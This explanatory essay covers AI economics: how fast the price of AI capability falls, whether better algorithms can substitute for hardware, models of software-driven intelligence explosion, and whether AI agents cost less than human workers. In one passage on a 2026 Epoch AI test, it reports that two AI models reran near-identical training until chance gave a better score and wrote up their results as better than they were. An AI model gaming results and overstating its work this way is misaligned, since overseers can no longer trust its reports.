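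The price gap between the best model and a good one therefore grows quickly. Over a year, the price of matching last year's best score falls by a factor of 5 to 10, while this year's best score costs 3 to 18 times what last year's did when it was set. A customer who accepts last year's best score therefore pays between 1/15 and 1/180 of the price of this year's best.

Developers also achieved part of the progress in benchmark scores by spending more on inference. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the yearly rate of improvement among frontier models fell by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by only 15–20% on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that scores on the latter two gained more from reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

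The extra cost of a new capability may not last long. Epoch AI argues that although users pay for inference every time, the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, matching o3's performance on ARC-AGI, which originally cost about $3,000 per task, would cost about $230 per task after one year and $18 after two. If it fell fivefold a year, the cost would be $600 after one year and $120 after two.

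### Why one index barely moves

Statistical agencies often measure inflation by tracking the prices of the same products from month to month, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for software. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to text and code models and found that their prices per token fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 log points) from January 2025 to July 2026.

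The fall is small because companies rarely change the price of a model after releasing it. They release a better model at a similar price, and an index that follows unchanged products leaves out the improvement. Zhu therefore built a second index that adjusts for quality. It combines 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability measure for each of 782 models, and then uses the equation:

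ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a model with fixed capability changes over time. They fell by 0.51 log points a year, equivalent to a 40% annual fall in price, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average listed price rose about 7% a year over the same period, so all of the fall in quality-adjusted price came from the rising capability of the models on sale.

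Half of this decline came in two months of 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026.

These figures replace higher ones from the first version of Zhu's paper, which estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points, or 52%, a year. That version included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, and much of that month's fall reflected the change of source. The November version uses data only through July.

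It also withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task. Zhu had token counts for each model from only one period, July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. The resulting intervals include both a large rise and a large fall in price. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

### Why the methods disagree

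Converting all four results to the same units shows how far apart they are:

| Method | What it follows | Log points a year | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, unchanged models | The same models' prices per token | 0.07 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Average price per token at equal capability | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost per test at equal scores, frontier models only | 1.6–2.3 | 5- to 10-fold |
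| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a set score | 2.6 | 13-fold |

Correct measures of how far AI prices have fallen can differ widely, as a small hypothetical market shows. In January, the only model on sale costs $10 per million tokens and scores 60% on a test. By July its price hasn't changed, but a rival with the same score sells for $0.50 per million tokens and needs half as many tokens per question. An index that tracks only models sold in both months shows no fall. The geometric mean price of models with that score falls 4.5-fold, the lowest price per token falls 20-fold, and the lowest cost per question falls 40-fold.

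Restricting Zhu's data to the cheapest models closes only part of the gap. The lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year among those above the 75th percentile. Several models had already reached those levels by January 2025, so the fast early price drops that Roodman and Bye describe were probably over. Prices per token also leave out any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

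Zhu's main index also weights all models equally, regardless of how many people use them. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a similar index fell 7-fold a year unweighted and 22-fold a year when weighted by the number of tokens customers used. This subset is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that customers were moving to models with unusually large price falls.

Price at fixed performance is the best measure for a customer who needs only a certain level of ability and can switch models freely. Zhu's 7% is closer for a company that has built its software around one model and can't easily switch. The quality-adjusted index is better for measuring inflation across the whole market, though it should ideally be weighted by usage.

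### Does a cheaper test score mean cheaper AI?

All the faster estimates rely on benchmark scores, and a model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions and answers. If this contamination is more common in newer, cheaper models, they look as capable as older models when they are not, and the price of a given level of ability appears to fall faster than it does.

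Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Nine could be tested, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination could have caused this by raising some scores, but so could other differences between the models. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the main estimate of the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.34 log points. When Zhu treated the capability scores as exact, removing them reduced the estimate from 0.89 to 0.38 log points, or from a 2.4-fold yearly fall to a 1.5-fold one.

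Roodman's estimate could have the same problem. If the true rate were only 7-fold a year, the slowest rate Roodman and Bye report for any type of test, hardware's share would rise from 10–16% to 13–21%. Contamination would have to be very severe for hardware to be the main cause.

Developers can also train a model on problems similar to those in a test without copying any of them. The cost of reaching a given score on the test may then fall faster than the cost of other work. This problem especially affects methods that keep only the cheapest models for each score, because they select models that do unusually well on that one test. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the yearly fall in cost was 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold instead of 11.7-fold on AIME. For all open models on GPQA Diamond, the fall was 1.2-fold, less than hardware alone should have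 produced.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or different abilities. This is plausible, but if so, a model that matches o3-mini on GPQA Diamond may be worse at other tasks. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary added that real work involves retries, checking and human approval, and expected the total cost of that work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

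Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Subsidies could exaggerate the fall but are unlikely to explain most of it. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Even if companies charged the full cost at the start and only a tenth of it at the end, the cost would still have fallen 220-fold, or sixfold a year. To explain a continuing fall, the subsidy would also have to keep growing as a share of the cost.

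Evidence on actual running costs is limited. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest providers, said in 2025 that its models could earn more than six times what they cost to run, though it assumed that every customer paid the full price of its more expensive model. Companies that host other developers' open models have little reason to sell at a loss for years, and the prices of the most cost-efficient open models still fell more than fourfold a year. But these companies don't pay to train the models, so they can charge less than a developer would need to charge to recover its full costs.

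## Can better algorithms replace more hardware?

By 2023, developers could probably train a language model to a given level of performance with thousands of times less compute than in 2012. But much of that reduction appears only in large training runs, so developers also needed more hardware to achieve it. Finding better algorithms takes compute too, because researchers test their ideas by training models. AI now does some of this research, and economists have begun to ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

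### How much training compute algorithms save

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown tracked the compute needed to train a model as accurate as AlexNet. It fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They also cite Katja Grace's 2013 survey of older fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

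Language models are harder to compare, because nobody has retrained all the old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted scaling laws that allow for better methods over time, and counted as algorithmic progress any improvement that scale did not explain. On this measure, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

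Growth in compute still contributed more to performance than better algorithms did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the total gains from that study as about 22,000-fold for algorithms and 10 million-fold for compute. Counted in doublings, algorithms supplied 38% of the growth in effective compute.

Even that share may be too high. If the developers who train the largest models also tend to use the best methods, a statistical comparison can count some of the gains from compute as gains from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill suggesting that correcting for this kind of bias could cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

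### Why small models gained less

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They measured each new method by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C), which is the number of operations an old method uses, C, divided by the number the new method needs to match it. If a new method needs a fifth of the compute, its gain is 5.

They first took a small transformer and removed modern features one at a time, including its response function, its optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and its way of encoding the order of the tokens. Most of these features each cut compute by less than half. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, to transformers, they made computing 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances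 for better data and other methods that the team did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law with a loss floor of 1.9 to each design. The exponent, which sets how fast loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If two designs have the same exponent, one needs a fixed fraction of the other's compute at every scale. Because the transformer's exponent is higher, its compute advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and it grew from about 8-fold in the smaller runs to 29-fold in the larger ones. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements help small and large models about equally.

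The saving from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla correction also depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule put most of any extra compute into larger models instead of more data, which wastes a larger share of compute as runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a 3.7-fold saving from the correction for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and about a 130-fold saving at 10^26 FLOP.

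| Change, 2012–2023 | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | Little or not at all |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. It is a long extrapolation because the largest experiments used only about 10^17 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale in the table. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Developers have also spent years learning to tune transformers and much less time scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

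The total leaves out some progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text), though these models cost much more to run.

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of that gain didn't need more hardware, since transformers already beat LSTMs in small runs. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, about a fiftieth of AlexNet's, the gain from all these methods could be as low as 20-fold. That is 37% of the doublings gained at the 2023 scale, and the other doublings required more compute. A team whose compute never grew would have gained about 1.3-fold a year from better algorithms, no more than buyers gained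 from better chips.

Most of that additional compute came from larger budgets; better hardware supplied only about a quarter of the growth in training compute after 2012. Still, the result weakens the usual contrast between fast progress in algorithms and slow progress in hardware, because part of the measured algorithmic progress came from greater scale.

It also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which design is used for comparison. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

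*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to a future in which AI does the research. In the usual effective-compute formula, a large enough improvement in algorithms could replace any amount of hardware. In the paper's extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

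### Finding algorithms takes compute

Some ideas can be tested with little computing power. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, a new optimizer called Muon cut the training time by 21%. AI systems can also find improvements when the results are quick to check. One method, TTT-Discover, improved a piece of GPU code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions.

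Algorithmic ideas that help mainly at large scale are harder to test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such ideas may show only modest gains in small experiments, and that some might even make small models worse. Researchers then need a lot of compute to learn whether an idea works, so a shortage of compute slows the discovery of algorithms as well as their use.

More or better researchers could make up for some of that shortage by designing experiments carefully and choosing which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They describe research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

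F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, firms use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops helping.

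Suppose that researchers and compute have equal weight, and a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more compute. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold, and no number of researchers could more than double it. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the ratio of wages to compute prices with research compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the firms used far more of it per person. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

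They then measured compute in experiments instead of operations. An experiment on a near-frontier model needs more compute as the frontier advances, so they divided research compute by the compute used to train the firm's models. Operations became cheaper, but the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

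The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements, yet they write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results.

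The two versions may describe different kinds of research. Some improvements work equally well at every scale, including most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested. Researchers can study these with small experiments, so a clever researcher can save compute. A new architecture whose advantage grows with scale is closer to the second version. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such changes produced most of the gains up to 2023.

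If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of research compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company can run. Progress could then accelerate without more compute only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Could progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, a scenario known as a software-driven intelligence explosion. In the model, AI can improve research through greater capability or greater efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its research output per unit of compute on those tasks.

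Neither is enough alone. If L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labour that the chips can supply, measured in researchers, then total research capacity can't exceed the smaller of these two amounts:

L + X and L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this model, σ measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks in a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the chips can supply only the equivalent of 1,000 more researchers, capacity can at most double.

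Research also gets harder as people use up the easiest ideas. For progress to accelerate anyway, both of these conditions must hold:

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. In words, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research.

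Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates them from growth rates in log points a year. Four pooled studies suggest that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, while staff at leading laboratories grew by 0.86, or 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

The capability estimate relies on the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli also uses the time people needed for METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of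 the remaining research work. Dividing by the growth in staff and adjusting for σ gives capability returns of 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

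Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence and the data are too poor for a precise probability. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, which is a more robust finding.

The capability estimate depends on just 15 test tasks that take people more than four hours. When Tadepalli also counted tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the horizon automated much less of the remaining work. If we use that lower figure and keep the other inputs the same, the capability returns would be about 1.4, still above 1.

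The efficiency estimate matters more but is weaker. It draws on four studies, whose estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. The lowest is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale, a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years. Used alone, it would put the efficiency returns at only 0.1. The highest, which is based on the falling price of running open models, would put them at 1.36. (Tadepalli quotes an older version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper with a total of 6,930-fold, but the 2.6-fold part is the same in both versions.)

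The price-based figure suits the model better, because the model is about the cost of running AI researchers. But the figure includes savings from training small AI models for longer, and developers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep adding training compute, so 1.36 is probably too high for this purpose.

Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute. It leaves out shortages of compute for training new models or running experiments, so it doesn't address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Tadepalli's alternative estimate, which counts experiment compute as a research input alongside staff, gives some idea of the effect. Inputs then grew by about 1.15 log points a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8, so progress would slow down on fixed hardware. Including other omitted factors could make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never takes over research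 completely, and there is no special role for an AI with better judgement than the best humans about which ideas to pursue.

### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. The models had to improve on a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after pretraining. The researchers judged success against a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

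On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and the gain seemed to come from methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

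The models in this test were limited by ability, and more compute would probably not have helped much, since they were already using some of what they had to chase random variation. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training also failed to match its result, which suggests that they have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. However, the test covers only one invention, and a model that can't do a whole project alone may still speed up the people who can.

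METR examined AI's help with research and development at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies largely on evidence the public can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

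METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to do best.

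METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human researchers) less than a year away.

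But METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic could have kept up this pace on fixed hardware. Growth in training compute could have been necessary even if it didn't accelerate. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and a shortage of compute for experiments would be hard to detect in a company whose supply was growing that quickly.

OpenAI's data have the same problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and more available compute. Both probably helped, but the data don't show how much Codex would have increased the number of experiments without the extra compute.

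## Is it cost or ability that keeps AI from doing human work?

The leading AI agents of early 2026 typically completed software tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would have cost, according to an analysis of METR's test data. If that is even roughly right, the price of computing is not stopping companies from giving such work to AI. But an earlier analysis of METR's data had suggested that the best agents were becoming about as expensive as people. The two analyses differ mainly in how they define the cost of a task.

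### Cost before agents

Cost did hold back computer vision, an earlier kind of AI. In 2024, Maja Svanberg and co-authors estimated that, of the wages paid for tasks vision systems could do, only 23% went to tasks that would be cheaper to automate than to leave to workers. They give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking the food takes about 6% of their time, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom vision system would cost. Li and colleagues later estimated that the share of these wages worth automating was about 11% for individual firms.

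With a general-purpose model, a customer with a small job buys only the tokens the job needs. But the customer pays for tokens on every task, which can become expensive as tasks get longer.

### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the price of agents' work had changed as their 50% time horizons grew. Over about seven years, the horizon rose from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, while models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Together, these increases imply up to 400 million times more compute per task, for tasks that were only a few thousand times longer. Better chips and methods offset some of this, but nobody had worked out how much.

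Ord proposed a simple measure:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon ÷ length of the horizon

The hourly cost is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If the length of the longest tasks AI can do and the cost of doing them both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and AI remains as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the length, those tasks become less and less worth giving to AI.

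Ord used a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the spending limit per task. The line for people is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models rise and then flatten. METR's total spending on each model can't show whether cost or ability is the limit, because METR keeps running a model until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes long after that.

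Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost, meaning the budget divided by the horizon the model reaches with it, is lowest. At that point, a 1% larger budget buys a 1% longer horizon. At the "saturation point", a 1% longer horizon requires a 10% larger budget. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
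|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot. On these figures, GPT-5 needs a budget of about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach two hours, so about 25 times as much money buys less than three times the horizon. A task at o3's full horizon costs $525, compared with the $180 a person would charge, and o3 fails half the time.

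Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The figures for OpenAI's models are doubtful, as Ord pointed out, because METR estimated them from the costs of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. The true costs could be several times lower. Dividing o3's $350 by three would give $117, just below the human rate. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. Ord also had only a handful of models and did not plot their hourly costs against their release dates, so the rise over time is inferred from differences between models.

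### A budget is not a price

In 2026 a critic used METR's records of individual tasks to argue that Ord's method greatly overstates hourly costs. METR calculates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Successes on very long tasks raise the curve and lengthen the horizon. In the chart Ord used, a run that hits the spending limit counts as a failure, so a model reaches its full horizon only if the limit is high enough to pay for its most expensive long tasks. Ord divides that limit by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks.

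Suppose a model completes half of all two-hour tasks at $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks at $16 each. It then costs $1 per hour of task length on the first group and $2 on the second. With a limit of $5 per task, the eight-hour successes become failures and the fitted horizon drops below two hours. The limit would have to be $16 to bring the horizon back to two hours. Ord's method would then divide $16 by two hours to get $8 an hour, four times the model's hourly cost on its most expensive tasks.

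In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. As the limit rose above $10, most of the gain in its horizon came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. A person paid $120 an hour would charge $480 to $1,920 for such a task, so even a $100 success would be much cheaper. Across models, the critic found that dividing the spending limit by the horizon gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median hourly cost of successful tasks about as long as the horizon.

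The critic measures the cost ratio using only successful runs. For each model, the critic found the median ratio across tasks that the model completed and whose lengths were within roughly a quarter of its time horizon. This median was about 3% for leading models and had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer successful tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones either. On this reading, AI now costs more per task because the tasks are longer, and a person would charge more for the longer tasks too.

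The critic also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task for which:

probability of success × probability that a success stays within budget ≥ 50%

This horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether the budget was unlimited or limited to a fixed fraction of human cost, down to 1/32. A limit of 1/32 (3.1%) is close to the typical ratio, so it must exclude many successful runs and shorten the horizon. But at that rate of growth, a limit that halved the horizon would delay progress by only about three months.

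### How well the 3% holds up

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, while a company pays for failures as well. Its real cost is:

cost per success = cost of a successful run + failed runs per success × cost of a failed run

At the 50% horizon, a model fails once for each success. If each costs 3% of the human price, the total is 6%. If failures cost ten times as much as successes, because the model keeps trying until its budget runs out, the total is 33%. A failure would have to cost about 32 times as much as a success for the total to reach the human price. When the critic included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on them, but barely changed for most other models.

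Models may also succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which would make the 3% figure too low for a typical task. The figure is a median, so it leaves out the effect of a few very expensive runs that companies still have to pay for. The critic found ratios well below one at the 80% horizon too, where models complete most tasks and selection for cheap ones is weaker. The lack of an upward trend is more reliable than the 3% figure, since selection would hide a rise in costs only if it had become stronger over time.

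Token prices are another source of error. METR's data mostly give only a total token count, so the critic multiplied it by the average of each model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. But an agent rereads its earlier work many times, and developers charge much less for text they have already processed. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for text reread from a cache. The simple average of the input and output prices is $24. If 90% of an agent's tokens came from the cache and the rest were split evenly between new input and output, the true average would be about $2.60.

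Estimates made this way are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least where the token count includes reread text. The OpenRouter price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also twice what Anthropic charged. The critic checked the method against a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable. Correcting these errors would probably lower the estimated cost of AI, which would weaken Ord's argument further.

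A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A software engineer with a four-hour job may spend much of that time working out what the customer needs and how the change will affect the rest of the program. An agent without this knowledge may try many wrong approaches, and its costs could grow faster than the length of the task. We can therefore infer little about this kind of work from the 3% figure.

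Overall, the critic's argument about METR's tasks is stronger. Ord's curves usefully show how much a user must be willing to risk spending on a task to get the best performance, but they don't show what the task will cost on average. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion held in February before the critic's analysis appeared, Ord said the limited METR data gave only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Ord later commented on a draft of the critic's analysis.

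In the same discussion, Ben West questioned another assumption behind the comparison, that a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task. This follows from pricing both at a constant human wage. An agent that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that can only do the parts separately, since nobody has to divide up the work and put it back together. If so, a rising hourly cost could still be worth paying. Ord replied to other parts of West's comment but did not dispute this one.

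### Do high costs last?

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that high costs don't last. It said Ord had compared only models that were among the best at their release, leaving out the cheaper ones that later match them. On FrontierMath, for example, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of fivefold a year.

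Epoch AI put the general rate at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, slower than Roodman's later estimate. However, Epoch AI warned that small models trained to imitate large ones seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks. There may also be a size below which no model can work well as a general agent.

Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning has made models more capable largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which cost the user more. A price that will fall in two years does little to help someone who needs the newest abilities now, but two years is a short wait for most work. The critic's figures also suggest that agents were already much cheaper than people on many tasks.

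### What more money can buy

If agents cost only 3% as much as people, companies could spend about 30 times as much on agents for each task before people became cheaper. How much the extra spending would achieve depends on how easily someone can check the work.

Software that comes with thorough tests is the best case for AI, which can use the tests to check its own progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, models with a budget similar to a person's could complete half of the large programming tasks of this kind that would take a person between a month and several years. The tasks they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter. AI can do more of this work with a larger budget, so the budget does limit what it can do.

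On other tasks, the obvious way to spend more is to run an agent again whenever it fails. Ord has suggested a simple model of this, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

A model's 50% horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time. It succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice that long and an eighth of tasks three times that long, so a task of length t takes an average of 2^(t/h) attempts per success. If each attempt costs 3% as much as paying a human to do the task, the model costs as much as the human when it needs about 33 attempts, which happens on tasks about five times as long as its horizon.

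Tremlett and Ord also discuss work by Gus Hamilton, which Ord found fairly convincing, showing that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If so, the chance of success falls more slowly on long tasks. Replacing t/h with (t/h)^0.6 to fit this pattern makes retries more worthwhile and moves the break-even point to about 15 times the horizon.

Both calculations assume that someone can recognise a successful attempt at no cost. For most office work, a person has to check the result. The table shows how long a task can be before AI costs as much as a person, measured in multiples of the model's horizon, with and without a check that costs 10% of the human price:

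| AI cost per attempt | Cost of checking | Constant chance of failure | Falling chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 5.1 | 15 |
| 0.3% | None | 8.4 | 35 |
| 3% | 10% | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.3% | 10% | 3.3 | 7.2 |

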